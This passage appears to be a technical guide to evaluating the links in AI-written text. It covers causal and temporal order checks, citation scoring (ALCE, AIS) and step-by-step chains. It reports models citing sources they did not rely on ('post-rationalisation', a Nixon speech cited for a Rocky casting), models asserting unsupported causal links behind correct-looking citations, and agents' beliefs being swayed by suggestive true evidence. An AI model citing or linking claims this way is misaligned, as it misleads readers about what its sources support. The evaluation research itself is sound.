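Even then, the result doesn't show how often the checker rejects sound links, which is what an evaluator most needs to know. About 1,000 of the 4,490 links would be sound, and the checker made about 286 mistakes, so it could have rejected anywhere from none to 28% of the sound links. With so many false links in the data, overall accuracy hardly distinguishes these possibilities, but the difference matters on ordinary text. If ten of 100 links were false, a 28% false-alarm rate would flag about 25 of the 90 sound ones.

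Planted errors are still useful for testing whether a checker can detect links at all. To learn whether its verdicts are reliable, an evaluator needs a test set with many sound links, and separate accuracy figures for sound and false links.

### Links the checker gets wrong

The method did best on causal links, at 77%, and worst on concessive ones, at 65%. Xie and colleagues read 50 of its errors and described three patterns, but did not count how often each occurred.

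Ambiguous connectives led the method to assign the wrong types to some links. One example was the claim that quasars form independently of growing supermassive black holes "when" scientists believe that quasar jets move at almost light speed. The annotators read "when" as introducing a condition, but the method labeled it as a time. The sentence is odd on either reading, and people probably don't write many like it. The claim about how quasars form is also false by itself, since growing black holes power quasars, so this is one of the errors a fact check could catch.

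The method also missed links with weak connectives. For example, it found no relation in the sentence that joins coral bleaching and the decline of reef fish with "meanwhile". Changing the model that detects relations made little difference, as the five models found between 75% and 81% of the links.

The panel of models also accepted overstated links, including the one in the sentence about Earth's axial tilt. The evidence supports the link itself, and the sentence's only error is the word "completely". An evaluator could guard against this by asking whether each link exists and whether it is as strong as stated.

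### True events in a false order

Checking explicit relations misses some of what readers infer from a text. Kekatos and colleagues cite Chan and colleagues' observation that even a logically sound claim can mislead, because readers infer more than its premises support. The order in which a text presents events is an obvious source of such inferences.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called MontageLie. In its opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A version that puts the outing first contains only events that happened, but it makes the outing look like the reason for the violence.

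MontageLie has 1,303 items, drawn from summaries of television episodes and books. For each one, gpt-4o-mini listed the events of a correct summary in order, software shuffled the list, and the model wrote a new summary from the shuffled events. Zheng and colleagues measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs whose order was reversed. In the easiest version, 80% to 90% of pairs were reversed. In the hardest, 5% to 15% were, which is three to six of the 45 pairs in a ten-event story. Human checkers reviewed 200 of the false summaries and confirmed that nearly all kept the events but changed the meaning.

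An evaluator had to score each summary against the original text, and a good one would score correct summaries higher than false ones. The measure of success was AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct summary scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two correct summaries score 0.9 and 0.7, and two false ones score 0.8 and 0.6. The correct summary scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 75%. Guessing gives 50%, and so does answering "false" every time, whatever the mix of correct and false summaries, because every pair is then a tie. This makes AUC a safer measure than accuracy for data like LoReFact.

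| Evaluator | Easiest | Hardest | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore, using gpt-4o-mini | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |
| AlignScore, which checks each sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| gpt-4o-mini, reading the whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, using gpt-4o-mini | 69.1 | 57.9 | 65.3 |

FActScore did no better than chance. The comparison with gpt-4o-mini is the most informative because the same model did the checking in both cases. It scored 64 when given the whole summary and 50 when given one fact at a time, so splitting the text removed information needed to detect the error. The score of 64 is also poor, though it was the best among the existing evaluators.

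Zheng and colleagues then built DoveScore, which adds a check of the order. It separates facts about events from descriptive facts, such as that octopuses have three hearts, and checks each against the source. It then sorts the supported events twice, by their order in the source and by their order in the summary, and compares the two lists:

DoveScore = w × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − w) × (share of descriptive facts supported).

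Here w is the proportion of facts that are events, and the order score is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. A summary might tell Amy's story with the outing first, then the violence, then the break-up, and add one true description. The outing is out of order with both other events, so two of the three pairs are wrong and the order score is 1/3. The summary scores 0.75 × 1 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, whereas FActScore would give it 1.0.

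DoveScore beat FActScore by nearly 15 points. It beat gpt-4o-mini, which read the whole text, by only one point, and did slightly worse than it on the hardest items. DoveScore's main advantage is that it shows which part of a summary failed.

It also checks only the order of events, which can rule out a cause but can't establish one. If the database crashed at 09:18 and the website went offline two minutes later because of an expired certificate, an answer that blames the crash would not be marked down, because it has both events in the right order.

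### Flashbacks and newer models

Writers often tell true events out of order on purpose, so a checker has to check the order a text asserts, which may differ from the order of its sentences. *Beyond the Evidence Coherence Trap* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this called ChronoFake, with 9,925 articles that give real events a false chronology and about 20,800 true articles. Half of the true articles use flashbacks, so a checker that objected to every flashback would do badly.

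Wang and colleagues begin with a real example, a claim that the American congressman Adam Schiff gave his account of a call between President Trump and Ukraine's president before the White House released its memorandum of it. The White House had actually released the memorandum the day before he gave his account. Searching for each event separately confirms that it happened. They add that a search can also return evidence about a similar event from the wrong period, which makes the false story look better supported. Their method works out the order of events in the article and in the evidence, then compares the two. They report that it outperforms existing methods on ChronoFake.

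Language models, including recent ones, struggle to work out the order of events that a text asserts. In *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-6-Luna correctly ordered 44% of before-and-after pairs when the text told them in sequence and 28% when it told them in reverse. DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen models also did worse on the reversed pairs. The effect wasn't statistically significant after controls, but the paper explains that its controls would have hidden a real effect. DoveScore's sorting step depends on this ability, so flashbacks may lower its accuracy.

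The models in the MontageLie tests date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would probably do better. *LongNovel* (2026) gives some idea of how much. It tested models on summaries of long passages from novels. Half of the summaries contained errors, drawn from eight kinds that included false causes and wrong time order. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-v4-flash reached a balanced accuracy of 74% to 83%, depending on the length of the passage. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, so giving the same answer every time scores 50%. The main results combine all eight kinds of error, so they may overstate how well the models detect false causes, which are presumably harder to find than wrong names.

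There is reason to expect that false links will remain hard for models to detect. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found that when true fragments merely suggested a claim, 12 of 14 models accepted it more than 65% of the time. A model that fills in missing links as it reads is less likely to notice that the evidence doesn't contain them.

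### Facts about the wrong person

Identity links need a different check, which has existed since 2024. Chiang and Lee asked models for biographies of people who share a name with someone else on Wikipedia. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to an American football figure. The paragraph still scored 100% on FActScore, because each fact had support on some Wikipedia page.

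The revised score, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks the whole group against the single Wikipedia page that fits it best. When people did the scoring, switching from FActScore to D-FActScore lowered the score for Llama's biographies from 94.8% to 78.4%, but ChatGPT's only from 98.3% to 92.1%. Llama scored higher than another model, Tulu, on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore, because Llama copied its sources more closely but mixed up the people more often.

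D-FActScore still gives partial credit to a biography that merges different people. One that combined three men called John Hemming scored 71%. The metric also covers only identity, not causal links. Chiang and Lee mention this among their limitations, with the example that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. They left such links for later work and noted that earlier methods didn't evaluate them either.

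### Consistent evidence is not a checked link

Some methods use a graph of logical relations to score individual claims, which may look like checking the links between them. For example, *FACTREASONER* (Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues, 2025) splits an answer into atomic claims, retrieves passages for them, and asks a model which passages entail or contradict which claims. One version also looks for agreement and contradiction among the passages. The method then uses the graph of these relations to calculate the probability that each claim is true.

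In FactReasoner's worked example, one passage supports a claim with probability 0.8 and another contradicts it with probability 0.9. The method treats retrieved passages as 99% reliable and starts the claim at a 50% probability of being true, which the two passages lower to 32%. Adding a third passage that contradicts the second raises it to 59%. On biographies that people had labelled fact by fact, FactReasoner reached an F1 of 0.83 with a Llama model, compared with 0.73 for FActScore.

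All these relations involve the evidence, so the graph doesn't connect one claim in the answer to another, and none of its relations stands for "because". Given the two facts about Mars, FactReasoner would find good support for both without checking the link between them. Adding connections between claims wouldn't be enough, because the two facts are consistent. The sentence is false because of a third claim, that the smaller mass causes the slower rotation. If the splitter listed that claim separately, FactReasoner could test it like any other, and a passage explaining that a planet's spin comes from its formation would count against it.

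*Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compares the relations between events in the claim and in the evidence, such as "cause", "enable" and "prevent". Evidence supports the claim if it has the same relation between the same or similar events, and counts against it if the relation is the opposite. This is much closer to what a bridging claim needs, but some of the rules are lenient. The method accepts links through intermediate events as partial support, and it treats a closed loop of causal relations among four events as a sign that the evidence probably supports the claim. A plausible chain can satisfy such a rule even if no source asserts the connection.

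### Choosing the weight and reporting what the checker missed

Xie and colleagues give the links and the facts in a sentence equal weight and don't compare other weightings. A false link therefore lowers a sentence's score as much as getting every fact in it wrong. A sentence with two true facts and a false link scores 0.5, and so does a sentence with two false facts and a link that the checker accepts.

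An evaluator can choose the weight by deciding how many false facts a false link is worth. If a sentence has m facts and a false link should cost as much as k false ones, then

β = k ÷ (k + m).

In a sentence with two facts and a link between them, a false link counts as much as one false fact if the link has a weight of 1/3. A lower weight might be justified for a summary of a football match. In medical advice, a false link may be worse than any single false fact because the reader acts on the stated reason.

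Evaluators also need to decide in advance how to score a link when one of its facts is false. "B because A" can't be true if A is false, so a strict checker will penalise the sentence twice, once for the fact and once for the link. Checkers can instead ask whether A would explain B if both were true, which keeps the two scores separate.

Any weight is partly a matter of judgement, so the evaluator should check whether the conclusion depends on it. Suppose every sentence contains a link, and model A gets 95% for facts and 60% for links while model B gets 88% and 80%. Model A gets the higher combined score only if the weight on links is below about 0.26. Someone who sees only the combined scores can't tell that the choice of weight decided the result.

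Weighting can't correct for links that the checker misses. Suppose an answer has ten sentences, each with true facts and a link, and four of the links are false. At equal weights, a checker that finds every link and judges it correctly gives the answer 80%, while one that finds only two of the false links gives it 90%. LoReFact may show the same effect. Answers in the natural sciences scored highest of the four subject areas, at 67%, and the checker found the smallest share of links there, 74%. Those answers also had the smallest share of false links, which explains part of their higher score.

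Xie and colleagues therefore recommend reading the score together with link recall, the share of links that the checker identified as links. A checker that marks a link in every sentence gets 100% recall, so the evaluator should also label a sample by hand and report the false alarms. A useful report might read: "The sample had 50 links, 40 of them sound. The checker found 42 links and marked 11 of them as false. Seven of those were false and four were sound."

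## Checking whether the sources support a link

Many AI systems cite sources, so an evaluator can check a link against those sources. But an answer can cite a good source for every fact and still have no source for the link. Suppose an AI assistant has two documents about the website outage. A server log records that the database crashed at 09:18, and a status page records that the website went offline at 09:20. The assistant writes "The database crashed, which took the website offline" and cites both. Each document supports one of these facts, but neither connects the crash to the outage.

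*Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same problem in summaries, where adding a plausible cause to a reported event can create an unsupported claim even when every name is correct. It recommends testing citations on sentences with two clauses and two sources, and asking whether the sources jointly support both clauses. The question has to be stricter for a link, because the log and the status page support both clauses but not the words that join them.

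### Citation recall and precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced two citation scores that later researchers often use. They are part of a benchmark called ALCE, which splits an answer into sentences and evaluates the citations with a model trained to recognise entailment.

*Citation recall* is a score for a sentence. The judge reads all the passages the sentence cites, joined into one text. Recall is 1 if that text entails the sentence, and 0 if it doesn't or if the sentence has no citation.

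*Citation precision* is a score for a single citation, and its purpose is to find irrelevant ones. Let φ(P, s) be 1 when text P entails sentence s, and 0 otherwise. If C is the set of cited passages, a passage c is irrelevant when

φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(C without c, s) = 1.

A cited passage is irrelevant if it doesn't support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support the sentence without it. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the passage is not irrelevant. An answer's recall is the average recall of its sentences, and its precision is the average score of its citations.

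The log and the status page together don't entail the outage sentence, so its recall is 0. A citation's precision can be 1 only if the sentence's recall is 1, so both citations have a precision of 0. In principle, then, ALCE's scores reflect the missing support for the link. But they depend on one yes-or-no judgement about whether the joined text entails the sentence. If the judge wrongly answers yes, recall becomes 1. Both citations also get a precision of 1, because removing either document leaves one that doesn't entail the sentence alone, so neither counts as irrelevant.

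Checking a claim against one document at a time doesn't solve the problem, because it also rejects sound inferences. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) gives an example about the politician Mohammad Najibullah. One source states that he was president of Afghanistan, and another states that Afghanistan's official languages are Pashto and Dari. Together they establish the official languages of his country, but neither does so alone.

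| Check | Najibullah's country (sound) | The outage (unsupported link) |
|---|---|---|
| Each fact against its own source | 2 of 2 supported | 2 of 2 supported |
| Whole sentence against each source singly | 0 of 2 support it | 0 of 2 support it |
| Whole sentence against both, careful judge | Recall 1, precision 1 and 1 | Recall 0, precision 0 and 0 |
| Whole sentence against both, lenient judge | Recall 1, precision 1 and 1 | Recall 1, precision 1 and 1 |

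Only a careful judge who reads the joined sources can tell the two sentences apart.

Automatic judges are not always that careful. Gao and colleagues' judge agreed with human raters on 85% of recall decisions and 78% of precision decisions, and it caught 82% of the sentences that people considered insufficiently supported. They don't report how well it judged links. According to *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, an entailment check may accept two sentences on similar topics even if their dates differ. A panel of judges may not help much. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that automatic judges disagree about whether a real passage supports a claim, and argues that a majority vote can't fix this because nothing ties the vote to a correct answer. It proposes measuring the judges against examples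 with known labels.

ALCE can also miss a link between sentences. Suppose the assistant writes "The database crashed" and cites the log, then "As a result, the website went offline" and cites the status page. Read alone, the second sentence leaves out the cause of the outage, so a judge could easily ignore "As a result" and mark it as supported.

Precision wrongly penalises some well-sourced answers for citing a separate source for each fact. Suppose the assistant also cites an engineer's report that the crash took the website offline. The report entails the whole sentence, so the log and the status page both count as irrelevant, and precision falls to 1/3. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their judge can't recognise partial support. Their human raters could, and under the raters' rules all three citations would count.

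### The "according to" test

ALCE's recall automates a standard for human raters. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a sentence s *attributable to identified sources*, or AIS, if a generic hearer would affirm "According to P, s" with a chosen level of confidence, where P is the set of sources the system provides. For the outage, the test sentence is "According to the server log and the status page, the database crash took the website offline." Someone who has read both documents should reject it.

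The standard handles links between sentences better than ALCE does, because raters judge what a sentence means in context. For example, they read "As a result, the website went offline" as "As a result of the database crash, the website went offline", so they have to assess the cause. Raters also have to reject wording that misrepresents a source even slightly or leaves out important context, which would cover many links that a text only implies.

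In Rashkin and colleagues' studies, raters judged each output as a whole and failed it if any part was unsupported. The outage report with 20 supported facts and one false link would therefore fail, despite its high factual precision. But a failing verdict alone doesn't show what went wrong. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (2025) describes an extension called AttrScore, with separate labels for claims that contradict a source and claims that go beyond it. Most unsupported links would get the second label, "extrapolatory".

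### Judging a link by hand

An evaluator can apply the "according to" test to a link in four steps.

1. Write the link as a full sentence. "The database crash took the website offline."
2. List the premises that the sources supply, and note which source supplies each. If a source states the link itself, the check is finished.
3. Name the missing premise, meaning the weakest statement that would get a reader from the listed premises to the link.
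4. Decide whether a reasonable reader would grant that premise without looking it up.

It is best to do the first step before opening the sources. Rashkin and colleagues had raters decide whether they understood an output before showing them the source, and found this order crucial for keeping the raters strict. People who can see the source tend to fill in what the output left out.

For the outage, the sources record the database crash, the loss of the website and the time of each. The missing premise is that the website can't run without the database and that nothing else took it offline. Many readers would accept the first part, but the documents give no reason to accept the second, because an expired security certificate could have left the same two records. The link is therefore unsupported. The assistant could safely have written that the website went offline two minutes after the database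 crashed, since that follows from the recorded times.

### Where inference becomes addition

Most disagreements will be about the fourth step. If raters can't grant any premise that the sources don't state, they will reject sound inferences that every reader makes. But if they can grant anything they happen to know, they will be checking whether the link is true instead of whether the sources support it.

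Cattan, Roit and colleagues (2026) give a useful definition of entailment in *Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation*. A text entails a claim if the claim follows from the text together with some background knowledge, but not from that knowledge alone. In their example, a report that boiling water spilled on Max's hand entails that water hotter than 80°C spilled on his hand, because readers know roughly how hot boiling water is. The report doesn't entail that water boils at 100°C, because readers already knew that.

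The second condition explains why the two Tambora documents don't support the link. A climate scientist who knows that the eruption caused the cold summer can make the link without them.

The definition still has a gap, because a rater could supply the conditional "if Tambora erupted and the next summer was cold, then the eruption caused the cold". This premise needs the documents, so it meets the definition, but it only restates the link. An evaluator must therefore also require that readers have some reason to accept the premise apart from the link itself. Cattan and colleagues let their raters use common knowledge and look up difficult terms, but not search the web to verify content. This limit also rules out premises that only a specialist would know.

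| The sources supply | The answer adds | Missing premise | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| George Harrison's birth date and the month his first solo album came out | He was 25 at the time | Arithmetic | Inference |
| Boiling water spilled on Max's hand | The water was hotter than 80°C | Water normally boils at about 100°C | Inference |
| The running times of three films | *The Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes | These films make up the trilogy, and the times are for the same edition | Depends on the reader |
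| A man had measles and died | He died of measles | Measles was the cause | Addition |
| Tambora erupted, and the next summer was cold | The eruption caused the cold | This eruption cooled those regions | Addition |

The Harrison and film examples come from Rashkin and colleagues, who list both as hard to judge. They told raters to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, but adding up the running times only helps someone who knows which films belong to the trilogy. The "reasonable reader" should probably be the person the answer is for, because a clinician will accept premises that a patient can't.

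*CiteEval* (2025) is more lenient. Its guidelines accept facts that raters can find in, or reasonably infer from, the question, the retrieved documents or the rest of the response. Anything else gets the citation number 0, which marks it as the model's own knowledge. Counting the response as evidence is risky for links, because one unsupported sentence can then be used to support the next. Wikipedia's rule against synthesis is much stricter and would reject almost everything in the table except the arithmetic.

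If the results include the missing premise for each link, a stricter reader can change the verdicts without repeating the work, so the evaluator doesn't have to decide for everyone which premises to grant. It also helps to count the links that a source states separately from those that depend on a granted premise.

### Separating quotation from inference

*HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) automates something close to the four steps. GPT-4o breaks a summary into claims that stay close to whole clauses, then sorts them into *extractive* claims, which the source directly supports or refutes, and *inferential* claims, which require reasoning over the source. The method discards opinions and other unverifiable claims.

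Two small entailment models check the extractive claims, which fail only if both models reject them. For an inferential claim, GPT-4o writes an argument with numbered premises and steps, listing the lines each step depends on. The model then checks each step.

One example is the claim that SriLankan Airlines currently has an all-Airbus fleet, apart from a discontinued air-taxi service. The source confirms that the airline abandoned the air taxis but contains nothing about the current fleet. The written argument puts each point on a separate line, so a reviewer can see which one made the claim fail and what evidence would change the verdict.

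HalluTree averaged 74.6% balanced accuracy across five datasets. GPT-4o scored 72.6% when it reasoned without this structure, and the best system, a small model trained for the task, scored 76.1%. Treating every claim as extractive lowered HalluTree's score to 67.2%, while treating them all as inferential lowered it only to 72.6%. So the written arguments seem to help, although the datasets mix all kinds of error and the paper gives no figure for links.

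The method can miss unsupported bridging claims because GPT-4o may use "elementary knowledge" as a premise without verifying it, and GPT-4o also decides what counts as elementary. "Smaller planets spin more slowly" could enter the argument about Mars this way, and every later step would still be valid. Reviewers should look first at the premises that have no source.

### Checking one relation at a time

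Cattan and colleagues take a different approach, called QASemConsistency. It turns a sentence into short questions and answers, each linking an event to one detail, such as who did it or where, how or why it happened.

In one of their examples, a man with measles had died in Swansea, and a post-mortem could not establish whether measles was the main cause. A machine-written summary called him "a man who died of measles". Two of the resulting pairs are "Who died? A man", which the article supports, and "How someone died? From measles", which it doesn't. FActScore's splitter would produce the claim "The man died of measles", which also fails, but without showing whether the death or the cause is wrong.

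Three raters judged each of about 3,100 pairs. For 27% of the events, the source supported some pairs and not others, so a single verdict per event would have hidden the difference. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.67 to about 0.78 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Pagnoni and colleagues had reported 0.58 for whole sentences.

Asking about each relation also led raters to notice errors that others had missed. Earlier raters, who had highlighted wrong words, passed ten of 74 summaries in which Cattan and colleagues' raters found something unsupported. On review, seven of the ten did contain an error. One described talks with Russia as an attempt to "broker" a ceasefire in Syria, whereas the source described an effort to sustain one. The question-and-answer pair that failed was "Why has someone suspended something? To try to broker a cessation of hostilities". This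 pair is slightly inaccurate, because the summary gave brokering a ceasefire as the purpose of the talks, not the reason for suspending them. Software that writes the questions can attach a reason to the wrong event, so evaluators should check the questions as well as the answers.

The software processes one sentence at a time, so it would probably miss a link that begins "As a result". Because the overall score is the share of supported pairs, here too a false cause can have little effect on the score if there are many true details. The summary about measles scored 7/12. When GPT-4o replaced the human raters, its balanced accuracy was between 76% and 82%.

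### When the model cites too little

A link can fail a citation check because the model left out the source that supports it. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) calls this *citation failure* and reserves *response failure* for answers that no combination of the available documents supports. In one example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document answers correctly but cites incomplete evidence.

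One study tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and measured citations only where the answer was correct. When one document was enough, GPT-5.2 cited it essentially every time. When a question required a chain of two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of them and Llama-3.3-70B cited 49%. Models usually cited the document containing the final answer and left out earlier ones in the chain. The earlier documents often supply the connecting premise, so the citations a reader most needs to check a link tend to be missing.

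*Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) found a similar pattern in logic problems. Of 230 claims that did not follow from the premises cited for them, 191 (83%) did follow from the problem's full set of premises. The proportion could be very different for open questions, which have no complete list of premises, but evaluators should still use the same check. When the cited sources don't support a link, the evaluator should test it against everything the model had available and record whether it passes. If it does, a developer can fix the problem by having the model cite more of that material. If it still fails, the link needs new evidence or should be removed.

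### Whether the model used the source

All of these checks measure citation correctness, or whether the source supports the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2025), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions*, distinguish this from citation faithfulness, or whether the model relied on the source when it produced the statement. Their formal definition also requires a faithful citation to be correct. Other researchers use "faithfulness" differently. For example, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* uses "citation faithfulness" in its title to mean what Wallat and colleagues call correctness.

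A model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany may be drawing on its training. If it then finds and cites a document that gives the same answer, the citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation*.

A model can also write a link from memory and then cite sources for it. It has probably encountered the claim that Tambora caused the cold summer of 1816 many times in training. Given the two Tambora documents, it can state the link from memory and cite both documents because they mention the events. If a search also finds a climate article that states the link, the model can cite that instead, and the citation will be correct whether or not the article influenced the answer. Models also learn popular explanations that are false, and they can cite a respectable source for those just as easily.

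Wallat and colleagues tested Command-R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents with citations. They gave it questions that people had typed into a search engine, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered a question and cited its sources. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers".
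2. The researchers added the cited phrase, here just the name, to the end of a document that the model had not cited for it.
3. The model answered the question again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered document for the same phrase.

In one case the altered document was Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address with "Carl Weathers" added at the end. The model cited it as a source for the casting of *Rocky*.

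| Document that received the phrase | Answers that repeated the phrase | Cited the altered document |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Judged relevant by the model, but not cited | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited for something else in the answer | 525 | 290 (55%) |

This is the source of the paper's statement that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. In the condition where the model cited altered documents most often, it cited 57% of them, counting only answers that repeated the original phrase. The figure doesn't measure how many of the model's ordinary citations are unfaithful.

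The experiment is also weaker evidence that the model answered from memory than the word "post-rationalisation" suggests. In the *Rocky* example, the model cited the Nixon speech alongside the two documents it had cited before, and it may have taken the name from those two. The result does show that matching words can be enough to attract a citation. To check whether the altered documents could have supplied the answers, Wallat and colleagues gave the model nothing else to read. It reproduced the phrase 14% to 21% of the time, compared with roughly 30% to 40% when it had the documents it originally cited. Most of the altered documents were therefore probably not real sources for the answer, but the low rate with the original documents also shows how unstable the model's answers were. The study tested only one model, and newer ones may behave differently.

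Word matching is a particular concern for links. A document that mentions both the crash and the outage matches nearly every word of "the database crash took the website offline", even if it gives a different cause for the outage.

### Citing while writing or afterwards

A system can add citations as it writes or attach them to a finished answer. Wallat and colleagues consider the second method unfaithful by design, because a source that the system looks up afterwards can't have influenced the text. A citation added this way can still be correct, and the evidence is mixed on which method produces correct citations more often.

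Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory and then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. Citation recall on one dataset was 27%, compared with 74% when the model read the passages first and cited them as it wrote. The answers written from memory were often right, but they didn't resemble any passage closely enough for the software to find a match.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, favour adding citations after the answer is written. They compared eight methods, nearly all using Llama-3.1-8B, and some of the methods that cited afterwards also searched for evidence and verified it. On ALCE's questions, the advanced method that cited afterwards covered 75% of the correct sources, compared with 37% for the one that cited while writing. Human raters found every claim properly backed in 78% of answers cited afterwards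 and 69% of answers cited during writing. On FEVER, a set of single claims to verify, citing while writing was more accurate (94% against 75%) but covered far fewer sources (27% against 74%).

These figures are hard to compare with ALCE's. Saxena and colleagues define recall as the share of known correct citations a method finds, whereas ALCE's recall measures whether the cited text entails the sentence. Saxena and colleagues define recall and coverage in almost the same words, but the two can't be the same measure. Their accuracy score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so a method with a recall of 27% could not score above 43%.

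The definition matters in practice for links. Saxena and colleagues' automatic scores compare lists of sources, so the outage sentence could get full marks by citing exactly the documents on an answer key. Only the study's human raters could have noticed the missing cause.

### Tracing a citation inside the model

Another way to find out which sources a model used is to look at its internal calculations. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a two-stage method for doing this, called MIRAGE.

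The first stage finds the words in an answer that depend on the documents. A language model writes by giving every possible next word, or piece of a word, a probability. MIRAGE calculates these probabilities at each position with the documents and again without them, and measures the difference:

mᵢ = KL(probabilities with documents ‖ probabilities without documents).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. A word counts as depending on the documents if its score is well above the average for the answer.

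The second stage traces each of these words to a source. MIRAGE compares the word the model wrote with the word the model would have written without the documents. It then uses gradients, which measure how much a small change in the input would alter the output, to find the parts of the documents that favoured the word the model wrote. MIRAGE cites the documents containing those parts.

When identifying which documents supported short answers in five languages, MIRAGE matched human judgements 79% to 87% of the time, depending on its settings. An entailment model given English translations of everything matched them 84% of the time.

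In one of their examples, a document explains that entering a code will stop a security alarm after someone sets it off by accident. The model wrote that entering the code prevents false alarms, and cited the document. An entailment model accepted the citation, probably because the wording was so similar. MIRAGE found no document that the sentence depended on, so it gave no citation.

That result is encouraging, but MIRAGE did not detect that the sentence was wrong, because it would also give no citation to a true sentence that the model wrote from memory. Qi and colleagues tested only models with up to 7 billion parameters, and the method needs access to a model's internal values, which companies don't usually provide for commercial systems. Buchmann and Gurevych found that methods based on attention, another internal signal, also became less accurate for the earlier documents in a chain.

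An evaluator with access to a model could apply MIRAGE to the connective. If the probabilities for "because" hardly change when MIRAGE removes the documents, the link may have come from memory. But MIRAGE keeps the earlier words of the answer, and those may be enough to make "because" likely. A small change is therefore only weak evidence about where the link came from.

### Faithful citations for unsound links

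A model can rely completely on its sources and still produce an unsupported link. The assistant may have learned of the crash only from the log and of the outage only from the status page. If the evaluator removed either document, the assistant would no longer write the sentence connecting the two events. Both citations would pass a test of reliance, but the assistant would still have added the causal link itself. A link can also be false despite a faithful citation if the source is wrong.

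Conversely, a model may write the Tambora link from memory and then cite a climate article it never used. The claim is still true and the article supports it, so readers can check the claim by reading the article, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

Faithfulness matters more when the evidence might change. Wallat and colleagues propose, but did not run, a test that alters the relevant information in a cited document. A faithful model should then change its statement or base it on something else. The evaluator could add a line to the status page attributing the outage to an expired certificate, then ask the question again. If the assistant still blames the database and cites the status page, it is not using that page to decide the cause. It could then give people investigating the next outage the same explanation whatever the documents contain.

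## Checking the steps of a multi-step explanation

An explanation often reaches its conclusion through several steps. Suppose the report on the outage gives this account of a bad quarter: a missed software update filled the disk, the full disk crashed the database, the crash took the website offline, the outage lost the company a day of orders, and the lost orders made it miss its sales target. The report concludes that the company missed its target because someone forgot an update.

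That account has six facts and five links. In a simple list, an error in one fact would leave the other five unaffected, but in a chain, one bad link disconnects the first event from the last. If an expired certificate took the website offline, the update had nothing to do with the sales target, even though all six facts are true and the other four links hold. An evaluator therefore has to check both that each step is true and that it follows from what comes before.

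### How small doubts add up

If each of the five links has a 0.9 probability of being sound, and the links are independent, the probability that all five are sound is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.

If each link in a five-link chain independently has a 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all five are sound is 59%. With ten links, it falls to 35%. For a five-link chain to be sound 90% of the time, each link would need to be sound about 98% of the time.

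Real links are rarely independent. If each link is sound 90% of the time overall, the chance that all five are sound can be anywhere from 50%, if no chain ever has more than one bad link, to 90%, if bad links always occur all five together. The 59% figure still holds without independence if 0.9 is the chance that each link is sound *given that all the earlier ones are*.

Errors in model-written chains seem to cluster. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematicians graded every step of 200 solutions to competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right but only 4 of its 72 solutions (6%) entirely right. Solutions in the dataset averaged about nine steps, and even if 60% of steps were right, nine independent steps would all be right only 1% of the time. Some of the clustering comes from some problems being harder than others, and some from the grading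 rule, which counts a step as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake.

An explanation can reach a true conclusion through a faulty step, so checking only the conclusion can miss the error. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 step-by-step solutions to maths problems. Experts looked for the first error in each. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step in the grade-school set and 51.8% in the hardest set.

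### Labelling and checking each step

An evaluator can check a chain as follows.

1. Split the explanation into steps and set aside any that the conclusion doesn't need.
2. Label each remaining step as bringing in a fact, drawing an inference, or both.
3. Check the facts against evidence.
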